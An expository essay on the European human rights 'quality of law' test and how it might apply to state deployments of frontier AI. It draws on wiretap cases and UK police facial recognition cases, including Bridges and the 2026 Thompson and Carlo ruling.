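# Frontier AI and the quality of law test in European human rights law

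## What the quality of law test asks

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty in which 46 European states promise to respect a list of rights. The European Court of Human Rights, often called the Strasbourg Court after the city where it sits, decides complaints that a state has broken that promise. Some of the rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no exceptions. Others, including Article 8 (private life, family life, home and correspondence), Article 10 (expression) and Article 11 (assembly and association), let a state limit the right on certain conditions. One condition is that the rules under which the state acts must have what lawyers call "quality of law". People must be able to find the rules and tell from them, well enough, when and on what conditions officials may use a power, and the rules must protect people against arbitrary use of that power.

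Judges developed the quality of law test in disputes about newspapers, prison letters and telephone taps, and they have rarely applied it to artificial intelligence. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper that staff of the European Court of Human Rights wrote for a judges' seminar, describes both the regulation of AI and the case law on it as still at an early stage. To judge whether a government's rules for using the most powerful AI systems would pass the test, one has to reason from the cases on surveillance and facial recognition.

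General-purpose AI means a model that can do many kinds of task, including tasks that neither its maker nor its buyer specified. The same model can translate witness statements and sort benefit claims, whereas facial recognition software only compares faces. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as new ones appear. An AI agent is a model that has access to tools and data, such as a mailbox or a database, and carries out steps by itself. A deployment is the use of an AI system in a particular setting, with its users, data, permissions and rules.

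### The order of a claim

A court deciding a claim under Article 8, 10 or 11 first asks whether a public authority has interfered with the right. If it has, the court then asks, in order, whether the law properly allowed the interference, whether the state had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. For the first of these questions, the wording in Article 8 is "in accordance with the law", and in the other two articles it is "prescribed by law". The two phrases mean the same thing, since the French text of the Convention, which has equal authority, uses one expression for both.

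Applicants can usually show interference easily. James Malone, whom the English police suspected of receiving stolen goods, learned that they had listened to one of his telephone calls under a warrant from the Home Secretary. The government refused to disclose whether there had been others. In *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights decided that it did not need this information, because English law and practice allowed secret tapping of a class of people that included Malone, and the existence of such a system already interfered with his rights.

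The Court took the same view of "metering", in which a device logged the numbers dialled from a telephone and the time and length of each call. The Post Office, which then ran the telephones, could properly keep these logs to bill its customers, but giving them to the police without the customer's consent was an interference. Malone could complain of the practice even though the police had never had his phone metered. This matters for AI, which uses records collected for other purposes. The Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection; Freedom of Expression and Freedom of Assembly*, part of its guide to AI and human rights, treats police storage or release of data about a person's private life as an interference, and states that the need for safeguards is greater when the processing is automatic.

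The aim seldom decides a case, because Article 8's list of permitted aims includes national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights, and a government can normally fit its purpose under one of them. The hard argument is about necessity, where the measure's benefits are weighed against its harms. According to the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, the state has to show that the measure meets a pressing social need, is proportionate to its aim and is the least restrictive means of achieving it. The Court allows national authorities some latitude in judging this, which it calls a margin of appreciation.

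The executive has no margin of discretion on the quality of law, which the UK Supreme Court called an absolute requirement in *Craig v HM Advocate* (2022), an extradition case. Two early Strasbourg cases show that this requirement is separate from the question of necessity. *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979) concerned an injunction that stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about children harmed by the drug thalidomide while their claims against the manufacturer, Distillers, were pending. According to a summary of *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom (No 1)*, the judges found that the injunction had a proper basis in law and a legitimate aim, but the newspaper won because the injunction was not necessary. In *Malone*, the Court accepted that the growth of organised crime had made telephone interception an indispensable tool for the police. It still found a violation because the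 rules were not good enough, and it never reached the question of whether the British system was necessary. Similarly, a ministry could not save a badly regulated AI tool by proving that it works.

The Strasbourg Court sometimes considers quality of law and necessity together. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), about police retention of fingerprints and DNA from people without convictions, it declined to rule on the quality of the law and decided the case on necessity, because it thought the two questions too closely related to be worth separating on those facts. The Court of Appeal pointed out in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the first British appeal on police facial recognition, that *Marper* had been decided on necessity without a ruling on the quality of the law.

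### What counts as law

The interference needs some basis in domestic law, but not necessarily a statute. English judges created the law of contempt of court, which was the ground for the thalidomide injunction. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Sunday Times* that unwritten law counts, because excluding it would strike at the roots of a common-law system. But the mere absence of a prohibition carries little weight. In *Malone*, the Post Office could lawfully give metering records to the police because no English rule prohibited it, yet the practice failed the test because no legal rules governed how officials used that freedom. The absence of a law against using an AI model would therefore be a weak argument for a government defending its use.

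Accessibility, the simplest of the elements, requires that people can find out which rules apply to them, with a lawyer's help if need be. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1983), a case about the censorship of prisoners' letters, the European Court of Human Rights held that the Prison Act and the Prison Rules met this requirement because they were public. The Orders and Instructions that told governors what to do in practice did not, because they were unpublished. Much of what determines how an AI tool behaves in an office could easily fail for the same reason, since it may be found only in staff guidance or in the instructions that configure the model.

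Under *Sunday Times*, a law is foreseeable if it is precise enough for citizens to regulate their conduct, which means that they can foresee the consequences of an action "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances". The Court did not require complete certainty. It thought that certainty was unattainable and that pursuing it would make law too rigid to keep up with events. It added that many laws are inevitably somewhat vague. The newspaper argued that the House of Lords had invented a new principle to stop the article, namely that nobody may prejudge an issue in a pending case. The Court pointed to earlier traces of the idea, including passages in a standard legal encyclopedia, and found the law precise enough for a well-advised newspaper to have foreseen the risk.

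Safeguards are the limits, authorisation, supervision and remedies that prevent a power from being used arbitrarily. In *Kruslin v France* (1990), another telephone-tapping case, French law did not define whose telephone a judge could order the police to tap, or for which offences. It also did not require the judge to set an end date, or specify when the police had to erase recordings of someone whom a court later acquitted. France could point to a practice on some of these matters, but the Strasbourg Court held that a practice without regulatory control was not enough. The list of required safeguards has grown since. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the Court required end-to-end safeguards for bulk interception, from authorisation to later review.

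### Powers that work in secret

The *Sunday Times* formula fits laws that people have to obey but, as the British government argued in *Malone*, it fits telephone tapping badly. A tapping power imposes no duty on the person whose calls are tapped, so that person has no conduct to regulate. The government concluded that it should be enough for the tapping to be lawful under English law.

The Strasbourg Court agreed with half of this. It accepted that foreseeability could not mean that suspects should be able to predict when the police were likely to listen in and change what they said. But it drew the opposite conclusion about how much the rules mattered. When officials act in secret, neither the target nor the public can watch them, so the risk of arbitrary use is greatest and written limits matter more. The public must be able to learn from the rules in what circumstances, and on what conditions,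 officials may use the power.

The United Kingdom failed this test, although British practice was in many ways decent. An official report and a White Paper had described its detailed procedures to the public, ministers had explained them in Parliament, and the statistics suggested that the Home Secretary signed fairly few warrants. But nobody could say with confidence which parts of the arrangement were law. The government maintained that the Post Office Act 1969 had fixed the practice of 1968 in statute, while the English judge who heard Malone's own case had read the Act differently. Ministers had also twice widened the definition of "serious crime", the condition for a police warrant, without going back to Parliament. The Court did not require every procedure to be in legislation, but it did require the essential elements of the power to be in rules that officials could not rewrite by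 themselves, and it found that they were not.

The version of foreseeability that *Malone* applied to wiretaps is probably the most useful part of the judgment for AI. Many AI deployments are not secret in the way that a phone tap is, but the people affected often won't know that a model has processed their file. In those cases, the wiretap version looks like a better fit than the ordinary one.

### Rules, not systems

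A court applies the quality of law test to the rules around a system, so it could not decide whether frontier AI in itself would pass. The most recent British example is the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people in real time. The claimants argued that the force's 2024 policy left officers too much discretion. They did not try to show that the technology was inherently unlawful, according to *High Court backs live facial recognition with clear legal limits*, a note on the case by the law firm DWF. The legal academic William Page, in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also describes the issue as whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough.

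The test therefore applies to each deployment of frontier AI, and the same model can pass in one and fail in another. A tax office that uses it to translate letters, under a short published policy with a narrow purpose, is in a different position from a police force that uses it on seized phones with no policy. The system's properties still matter, because the rules have to be adequate for whatever it lets officials do. In *Kopp v Switzerland* (1998), another telephone surveillance case, the Strasbourg Court called for clear and detailed rules "especially as the technology available for use is continually becoming more sophisticated".

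It is less clear whether a court should examine the whole of a power or only its use in the case before it. *The Quality of Law* (van der Sloot, 2020) argues that the Strasbourg Court long examined only what officials had done to a particular applicant, and began to judge laws as such only from late 2015, in mass surveillance cases where there was no individual decision to examine. (Malone's success over metering, which nobody had used on him, suggests that the change was a little less sudden.) English judges have been warier. In *Bridges*, counsel cited an earlier dissent in which Lord Kerr wrote that what counts is "the potential reach of the power rather than its actual use", but the Court of Appeal preferred to examine the particular interference before it. The difference between reach and use is modest for a facial recognition van but could be enormous for a general-purpose model.

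### How strict the test is

The cases support two readings of how strict the test is. On one reading, the test is a sliding scale, so the more intrusive the measure, the more precise the rules must be. *Malone* already contains the idea that the necessary precision depends on the subject matter. In *MM v United Kingdom* (2012), on police records of cautions, the Strasbourg Court added that safeguards matter more as a recording system holds more data and more sensitive data. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal accepted the sliding scale, which it called the relativist approach, "as a matter of principle", and added that everything depends on how one applies it.

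The other reading comes from the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Lorraine Gallagher for Judicial Review* (2019). Gallagher lost a job offer at a day centre for adults with learning difficulties after a criminal record check showed old seatbelt convictions, not all of which she had disclosed. Another claimant's record consisted of a stolen sandwich, a stolen book worth 99p and a failure to answer bail. The claimants argued that rules covering such trivial matters were too broad to have the quality of law.

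Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, disagreed. He held that a measure either has the quality of law or does not, because the test concerns the rules themselves, not their effect on one person. He worried that if the disclosure scheme failed this test, it would fail for murderers and child abusers as well as for someone who stole a sandwich, and no argument about protecting children could rescue it. He therefore kept the test narrow, so that it catches only powers that depend in practice on the will of whoever exercises them and rules so vague that they have the same effect. He treated how much discretion is too much as a question of degree, to be decided under proportionality. The disclosure rules passed because they were mandatory and exact and left nobody any discretion. But the rule that exposed every conviction of anyone who had more than one, and the disclosure of reprimands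 given to children, failed on proportionality.

Lord Kerr dissented on this point. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of his judgment, the fundamental requirement is that safeguards allow a proper assessment of whether an interference is proportionate, and clear, published rules do not guarantee that by themselves. He would have held that the scheme in England and Wales failed the test, and he suggested individual review in some cases as one way to fix it.

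The sliding scale and the yes-or-no question can be reconciled. A court can demand more precision for more intrusive powers and still have to answer yes or no, and Sumption himself quoted the passage in *Malone* about precision varying with the subject. Sumption and Kerr still disagree about whether a complaint of excessive breadth belongs under the quality of law test or under proportionality. Suppose a regulation obliged caseworkers to run every visa application through a language model. No official would be choosing anything, so on Sumption's reasoning the regulation might well have the quality of law, and every objection to it would have to wait for proportionality, where the government gets more latitude. On Kerr's reasoning, a court could object to the missing safeguards under the quality of law test. A further complication, which neither judge had reason to consider, is whether a model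 that may treat two similar files differently has something like a discretion of its own.

### The test in British courts

Malone had to take his case to Strasbourg after Sir Robert Megarry dismissed his civil action in England in February 1979, and the Strasbourg judgment came in August 1984. The Human Rights Act 1998 now makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with Convention rights unless a statute leaves it no choice. It also lets people sue in British courts, which must take the Strasbourg case law into account, so judges in London now apply the *Malone* test to police vans with cameras.

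The remedy depends on the kind of rule at fault. A court can declare a police policy unlawful, and the force then has to stop or rewrite it. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can declare it incompatible with the Convention under section 4 of the Human Rights Act 1998 and leave Parliament to decide what to do. The Court of Appeal made such a declaration about the older criminal records scheme in 2013, and the UK Supreme Court considered it in *R (T) v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* (2014). A government that puts an AI deployment on a statutory footing therefore has a stronger claim to have clear law, and faces a weaker remedy if a court disagrees.

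### Four kinds of deployment

How the test bears on AI depends heavily on who is using the system and for what.

State surveillance is the use of frontier AI closest to the decided cases. Police or intelligence agencies use a model to search, match or read data about people, either secretly, as with intercepted messages, or openly, as with cameras on a high street. Interference is rarely in doubt, so nearly all the argument is about the rules governing the surveillance.

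When a model supports official decisions, it summarises an asylum file, flags a benefit claim or drafts a refusal letter, and an official signs. The interference may lie in the handling of personal data, the decision itself, or both, and it can be hard to tell how much the official contributed to the result. *Gallagher* is a better guide to this kind of use than the wiretapping cases because it concerned rules for sorting people's records in bulk.

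An AI agent acting for the state queries the databases, writes to the claimant and closes the case. A person may check a sample of the results afterwards, or none. The old cases all rest on the assumption that an official holds the discretion and can be bound by rules. An agent's power is limited partly by its permissions, which determine the records it can open and the actions it can take without approval.

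Private services to the public, such as a company's chatbot or companion app, fit the test least well, because the Convention binds states and Article 8 refers to interference "by a public authority". The Convention can still affect these services through positive obligations, which require states to protect people from one another and from companies. The test can also apply more directly when a company passes its records to the state. In *Malone*, the Post Office's billing records raised no difficulty until it passed them to the police, and a chatbot company holds far more revealing records than a list of dialled numbers.

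## The view that existing law and published policy are enough

For years the British government maintained that the police needed no new statute for facial recognition, because existing law and the forces' own published policies already regulated it. In a written answer reproduced in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question*, a minister called this a "comprehensive legal framework" made up of the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, national guidance and police policies. According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson gave the House of Lords a similar list in July 2025 and added several regulators, but he also promised plans for a clearer framework.

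Parliament passed none of those Acts to regulate facial recognition, which is why the argument matters for frontier AI. If general statutes, ordinary police powers and a careful published policy can together meet the quality of law test, a ministry or police force could use a language model on people's files without waiting for Parliament to legislate. London's Metropolitan Police defended its facial recognition policy on this basis in January 2026 and won.

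### Powers without a statute

The argument rests on the common law duty of the police to prevent and detect crime, which carries a power to collect and keep information for that purpose. The mere absence of a prohibition had not been enough for the government in *Malone*. In the leading modern authority, *R (Catt) v Association of Chief Police Officers* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for the police, who had kept notes on an "extremism database" about Catt's presence at demonstrations. Some of the demonstrations involved serious disorder, though not on his part.

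Two passages by Lord Sumption in *Catt* directly support this view, and Holgate and Farbey (2026) rely on both in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. He held that the rules governing a power can be in a policy instead of a statute, as long as the policy operates within a legal framework and people can enforce it effectively. He also held that the rules need not answer every possible question in advance. But he said the police's common law power does not authorise "intrusive methods" such as entering private property or assaulting someone. Taking fingerprints or DNA therefore requires a statute. Photographing a face in the street does not, and the judges in *Bridges* treated live facial recognition the same way because it involves no physical contact or entry.

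Catt won his case in Strasbourg in 2019 on proportionality. As Holgate and Farbey point out, the Strasbourg Court did not rule on whether the database was in accordance with the law, so its judgment did not disturb Lord Sumption's account of what can count as law. The result is still awkward for anyone who relies on that account, because the Court found that a database the UK Supreme Court had accepted violated Article 8. A deployment may therefore pass the quality of law test on the basis of existing law and policy and still be unlawful for other reasons.

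### The argument from speed

Holders of this view also make the practical argument that an authority can rewrite a policy much faster than Parliament can pass an Act. The Met decided on 14 March 2024 to review its facial recognition policy and had a new one in force on 11 September. It adjusted the software even faster. The system alerts officers when the similarity score between two faces passes a threshold, which the Met raised from 0.6 to 0.62 on 11 July 2024 and to 0.64 two weeks later. Between January and 10 September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year was false, and there were 12 false alerts in about the first nine months of 2025.

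Legislation has been slower. The Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December 2025, closed it on 12 February 2026 and promised to respond within 12 weeks. It responded on 4 November, saying that it intended to legislate but without publishing a bill. Developers of frontier AI release new models every few months, so a statute that named particular models or techniques could be out of date before it came into force.

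The argument is a good reason to keep detail out of statutes, but a weaker one for having no dedicated statute at all. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes to get the same agility by putting general rules, safeguards and oversight in an Act and the details of particular uses in secondary legislation. Relying on published policy is also in tension with *Malone*, where the Strasbourg Court wanted the essential elements of a power to be in rules that officials could not rewrite by themselves, because the Met wrote its policy and can replace it. A defender would answer that English courts generally hold a public body to its published policy unless it has good reason to depart from it, so the policy binds officers while it lasts. That addresses the risk that an officer ignores the policy, but not the risk that the force loosens it.

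### The Thompson and Carlo claim

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of gangs, walked past a facial recognition deployment near London Bridge station. The software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest for breaching bail after an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm. The officers doubted that they had the right man but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. A picture of his passport on his phone helped to establish his identity. Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that supported his case, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

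The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, the group's director, who had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because the Met had announced that it would use the cameras there. They sued in May 2024 over the policy then in force. The Met asked the court to pause the case while it finished its review, and accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and could make it seem more permissive than intended. After the new policy appeared, the Met paid Thompson a settlement and the claimants challenged the new policy instead of the old one, so no court ruled on the policy under which officers had stopped him.

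Big Brother Watch says the lawsuit led to the review and to the removal of some broad watchlist categories, such as "associates" of people already on a list. The Met had decided on a review ten weeks before the lawsuit, though only three weeks after the stop.

The claim that reached the hearing was narrow. The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use live facial recognition, and they made no argument about proportionality. Nobody disputed that the Met's policy was published and comprehensible. The claimants' counsel, Dan Squires KC, who had also acted for the claimant in *Bridges*, argued essentially that the policy left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. He concentrated on crime hotspots.

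### What the 2024 policy contains

The policy covers overt use only. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers. If nothing on the watchlist matches, it deletes the numbers immediately, and the operators see a blurred face. The Met must delete each watchlist within 24 hours. It may deploy the system only in three use cases, each with its own rules about who may be on the watchlist and where the cameras may go.

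| Use case | Occasion | Who may be on the watchlist | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hotspots | A crime hotspot, or an area where missing people are likely to be | Crime: suspects in the offence types approved for that hotspot, serious crime suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and offenders under public protection arrangements. Missing people: everyone the Met is seeking as missing | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300m |
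| B: protective security | Protection of critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat | Nine categories, including people with terrorism convictions, serious crime suspects and people under travel bans | The site and about 300m around it, or nearby transport access points |
| C: specific intelligence | Intelligence that an eligible person is likely to be at a place | Serious crime suspects, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime | That place |

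A crime hotspot is an area roughly 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. To find hotspots, the Met lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each with sides of 200 metres. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused (measured with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index) and the number of days on which crime occurred. It then adjusts each score for the scores of the surrounding hexagons, so that a crime just over the boundary still counts.

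An officer who wants a deployment applies in writing, with assessments of its effects on the community, equality and data protection. A group chaired by a deputy assistant commissioner considers bids for the equipment. A separate authorising officer approves the main offence types for the hotspot, which determine part of the watchlist. The many possible types range from theft to terrorism. During the deployment, officers keep logs, and the commander on the ground can stop it at any time. An alert alone is not sufficient grounds for an arrest or a search.

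The authorising officer must also assess whether the deployment is proportionate, and must refuse authorisation if it is not. The officer asks first whether the deployment is likely to achieve its policing aim, then whether something less intrusive would do, and finally whether the deployment strikes a fair balance between the aim and people's rights. The policy lists sensitive places, including clinics, places of worship, schools and polling stations, and warns about deterring people from protests. Deployments that affect more people are less likely to be proportionate.

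### Why the policy passed

On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim. Holgate and Farbey applied Lord Sumption's test from *Gallagher*, under which a power fails if its scope depends in practice on the will of the people who use it. Squires had argued that the officers' discretion was too broad. The judges replied that breadth alone does not make a power unlawful, and that the question is whether principles in law, policy or both stop officials from deciding arbitrarily, on a whim or out of malice. They contrasted two cases. In *Gillan and Quinton*, the Strasbourg case on counter-terrorism searches, officers could stop people on a hunch. In *R (Roberts) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search people for knives without individual suspicion. There, the authorising officer needed a reasonable belief based on evidence, the order covered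 a defined area for a limited time, and the police had to record their grounds.

The claimants tried to show how little the hotspot rule excluded. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated that the Met could deploy cameras in 85% of its district, or in 62% on a later calculation based on roads. The Met estimated that hotspots covered 25% of London and that it could physically set up cameras in 7.6%. The court refused to admit Utley's reports because it did not think that the percentage of the city covered determined whether a policy had the quality of law.

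That follows from Lord Sumption's narrow version of the test, in which a clear rule can be very wide. Under that version, the scale of mass scanning, which is the most natural objection to it, can be considered only under proportionality, which the claimants had not raised. An analyst working for the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, counted about 1.7 million people scanned in 130 deployments over the policy's first eight months, with an average of 15,537 names on the watchlist.

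The dispute over "operational experience" bore more directly on the test. The policy lets the Met identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality", and Squires argued that the experience criterion was too opaque and subjective for anyone to foresee how it would be applied. The judges disagreed because the experience has to indicate something specific, that crime in the area is in the top quarter or rising fast enough to be. They also accepted Proops's submission that the phrase meant the force's collective knowledge of policing London, not one officer's instinct. They thought that the public would expect the police to use what they know, and that a policy could not spell out every way experience might affect a decision.

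The answer is reasonable, but it depends on the surrounding rules. Without the quartile and the authorising officer, the same phrase would have been hard to distinguish from the "professional intuition" that failed in *Gillan and Quinton*.

The link between who is on a watchlist and where it is used is probably the weakest part of the judges' reasoning. Squires pointed out that someone who lives and offends in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The judges answered that, for much of the watchlist, the offence types approved for a hotspot determine which suspects are included. But Proops conceded that serious crime suspects, people wanted by the courts and offenders under public protection arrangements could be on the list for any hotspot. The judges replied that adding these names does not increase the intrusion on an innocent passer-by, whose face the software scans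 in any case, and that the policy's stated purposes and the proportionality assessment still constrain the police. Squires had argued that this assessment merely restates the law. The judges disagreed because the policy gives officers practical examples and a structured method, although it is still a police officer who applies that method.

The precision required of the rules also depended on how intrusive the court thought the technology was. Like *Bridges*, it placed live facial recognition somewhere between keeping photographs and keeping DNA. The Commission urged the judges to reconsider in light of advances in AI, but they declined, finding that the evidence did not show a significant change since 2020. A court could expect a more precise policy for a tool that reads private messages.

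Hannah Slarks, a barrister at the same chambers as Proops and Hogarth, says in Panopticon's *AI and Policing* that detailed policies written with close attention to the law are the easiest to defend. She adds that the Met had the *Bridges* judgment and so knew exactly what had troubled the Court of Appeal.

### What the court did not decide

The court did not consider whether scanning millions of faces is necessary in a democratic society, because of how the claimants framed their case. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues count five issues that the judges noted but could not decide because the claimants had not pleaded them properly.

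Squires suggested that the Met's policy could lead to more deployments in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges thought that he had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. They accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could lack the quality of law, which leaves room for a better-prepared claim. The Met's records also showed watchlists of exactly the same size at different places, which suggested that it was reusing them. The judges agreed that this was unlikely to be a coincidence, but they treated it as a question about how the Met applied the policy. They refused to consider permanent cameras because they thought the issue was speculative, although the Met had already installed some in part of Croydon, in south London.

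William Page, writing on the law blog Inforrm, concludes that the legality of the Met's policy rests on an incomplete analysis. That seems right, but it is a criticism of the claimants' case more than of the judgment. Squires did not propose any specific safeguard that the policy lacked, and the judges called this telling.

### What the Met has deployed since

Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's Commissioner, welcomed the ruling as significant, according to Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026). The force has since expanded its use of the technology. Its Croydon pilot, which ended in March 2026, used cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture and monitored remotely by staff. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests. In June the Met announced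 plans for similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of press reports from October, describes a plan for permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December.

The hotspot rules could cover a camera that stays on one street, but other parts of the policy are harder to apply. The policy is written for separate deployments, each with its own application, watchlist and proportionality assessment, and it is unclear how these requirements apply to a permanent camera.

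In November the Met gave 100 officers a handheld version for a trial, which will last six months according to Privacy International (2026). An officer photographs someone, and the software tries to identify them. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that the police are giving themselves a new power to identify people, and reports that almost a quarter of the uses in South Wales were on black and Asian people, who make up 7% of the population there. The April ruling settles little about the trial, because the 2024 policy covers a dedicated camera system that looks for people on a watchlist. With a phone, the officer chooses whose face to scan, which is closer to the problem in *Gillan and Quinton*.

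Ministers have given up the view that existing law is enough. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) announced a new statutory framework and an independent oversight body, without admitting that the police had been acting unlawfully. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) maintains that legal requirements already exist but calls them a "vast patchwork system". One of the promised rules would allow the police to use facial recognition only where they believe that wanted people could be present. The claimant in *Bridges* had asked for a stricter version of this rule, but the courts did not consider it necessary to meet the quality of law test. Parliament may therefore require more than the test does.

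Thompson said in April that he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that a court has granted or refused permission, so the High Court's decision stands.

### What a policy for a general-purpose model would need

A police force that wanted to use a language model to read witness statements, intelligence reports and the contents of seized phones, and hoped to rely on general law and a published policy as the Met did, could base its policy on the Met's. The policy would replace the three use cases with a list of permitted tasks and prohibit all others. It would replace the watchlist rules with rules on whose records the model may search and on what grounds, and the rules on locations with rules on which databases it may open.

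Several safeguards for live facial recognition have no obvious counterpart for language models. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* thought it crucial that the software deletes unmatched faces almost instantly, with no human seeing them. A model that summarises a suspect's messages also processes messages from the suspect's friends and family, and may include them in the summary. Authorisation is difficult as well. The Met approved 130 facial recognition deployments individually in eight months, while officers might ask a language model thousands of questions a day. A senior officer could approve each investigation instead of each question, but the approval would then specify much less about what the model does. The policy might also have to set out which version of the model the force uses, what standing instructions it has and who may change them.

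The hardest thing for a policy to regulate may be the wording of the questions officers ask. Live facial recognition only checks whether a face is on a watchlist, so rules about who can be on the watchlist and where the system can be used cover most of what an officer can do with it. An officer can ask a language model whether anything in a person's messages looks suspicious, which is close to the hunch that the courts have refused to accept, even if the model gives reasons. A policy could prohibit such open questions and allow only listed ones. A shorter list of questions would make the policy easier to defend, but the force would lose more of the benefit of a general-purpose model. *Thompson and Carlo* gives little guidance on how long the list could be.

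## The view that most deployments would fail without dedicated legislation

The Metropolitan Police won its 2026 case with a policy that it wrote and can replace. Civil liberties groups and some of the officials who oversee the police argue that letting a body write the limits on its own power is a weak check on that power, and that intrusive technology needs rules made by a legislature. On this view, most police uses of frontier AI would fail the quality of law test today, as would many uses by border, tax and benefits officials, because Parliament has passed no Act about them.

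The argument applies even when officers act in good faith. A police policy on a new tool assumes the tool will be used and deals with how, whereas a legislature has to decide, in public and with opponents present, whether the police should have it at all. StopWatch, a group that campaigns about stop and search, complained to the Home Office that forces have repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance first and looked for a legal justification later. It also matters who can loosen the rules. After *Malone*, where ministers had loosened them on their own, Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act 1985.

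The case law only partly supports this view, because unwritten law and published policy can both count as law. Its supporters therefore need to show that rules the police write for themselves tend to leave the important choices open. Their best evidence comes from a trial in South Wales.

### The South Wales trial

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 large public events between May 2017 and April 2019, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The system could scan 50 faces a second, and the force wanted to scan as many people as possible, perhaps 500,000 in all. Hardly any of them were of interest to the police. The watchlists held 400 to 800 people, mostly from custody photographs, and included suspects, escaped prisoners, missing people and people of only possible interest for intelligence purposes.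 When the software found a likely match, an officer compared the two images before anyone approached the person.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that police cameras had scanned his face twice. On 21 December 2017 he was in Queen Street, a busy shopping street, where a police van was scanning faces from 8am to 4pm. The watchlists covered 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. In March 2018 Bridges was protesting outside a defence exhibition, where the software correctly recognised a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before, and officers took no further action.

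The force had put up notices, posted on social media and handed out cards. Bridges said he noticed nothing until he was near the van, and the judges thought it reasonable to suppose that many others did not know either. The force could not check whether it had scanned him and, for pragmatic reasons, accepted that it had.

Bridges sued with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. The Divisional Court, a High Court bench of two judges, dismissed his claim in September 2019. It found that three layers of rules, together with the police's common law powers, provided a sufficient legal framework.

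| Layer | What it required | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act 2018, Part 3 | Biometric processing must be strictly necessary for a law enforcement purpose, meet a listed condition and have a policy document behind it | Any proper law enforcement purpose will do |
| Surveillance Camera Code of Practice (2013) | A specified purpose, a pressing need, and a human decision before anyone suffers harm. The police must have regard to the code, but a breach does not in itself make them liable | Who can be on a watchlist and where cameras can go |
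| The force's own documents | A written rationale for each watchlist and deployment, and no more than 2,000 images | A catch-all watchlist category, and any location |

### Who and where

On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It accepted much of the lower court's analysis but found that the three layers together left individual officers "too much discretion" on two matters, which counsel and judges called the "who question" and the "where question".

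The "who" question concerned the watchlist. One of the force's documents listed people wanted for an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories because they were objective, but the last could cover anyone the police were interested in. A later document, the data protection impact assessment, left out that category, so the force's documents were inconsistent about whom it was looking for. In its operating procedure, the force told officers to consider the size of the watchlist, the quality and origin of the images and the reasons for including someone. These factors helped officers build a good watchlist but did not determine who could be on it.

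The force's barrister could identify almost nothing that governed where the system could be used. According to the impact assessment, the force had used it at all types of event, from music and sport to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described what the police had done but did not require anything of them. They noted, for example, that no document limited deployments to places where officers had reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be present.

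A force that buys a general-purpose model could easily repeat the mistake by writing that staff use the assistant for a range of tasks, including summarising, searching and drafting, which would not limit anyone's use of it. Similarly, although the software already deleted unmatched faces almost at once, the court wanted the rules to require the deletion, not just mention it. A supplier can change a frontier model's behaviour with an update, so a description of how the model handles data may soon be out of date.

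The judgment is also of little help to authorities that call their deployment a pilot. The Divisional Court had taken into account that South Wales Police was running a trial and might improve its policies as it went. The Court of Appeal found this "a little curious", because a trial of new technology has to pass the same yes-or-no test as anything else.

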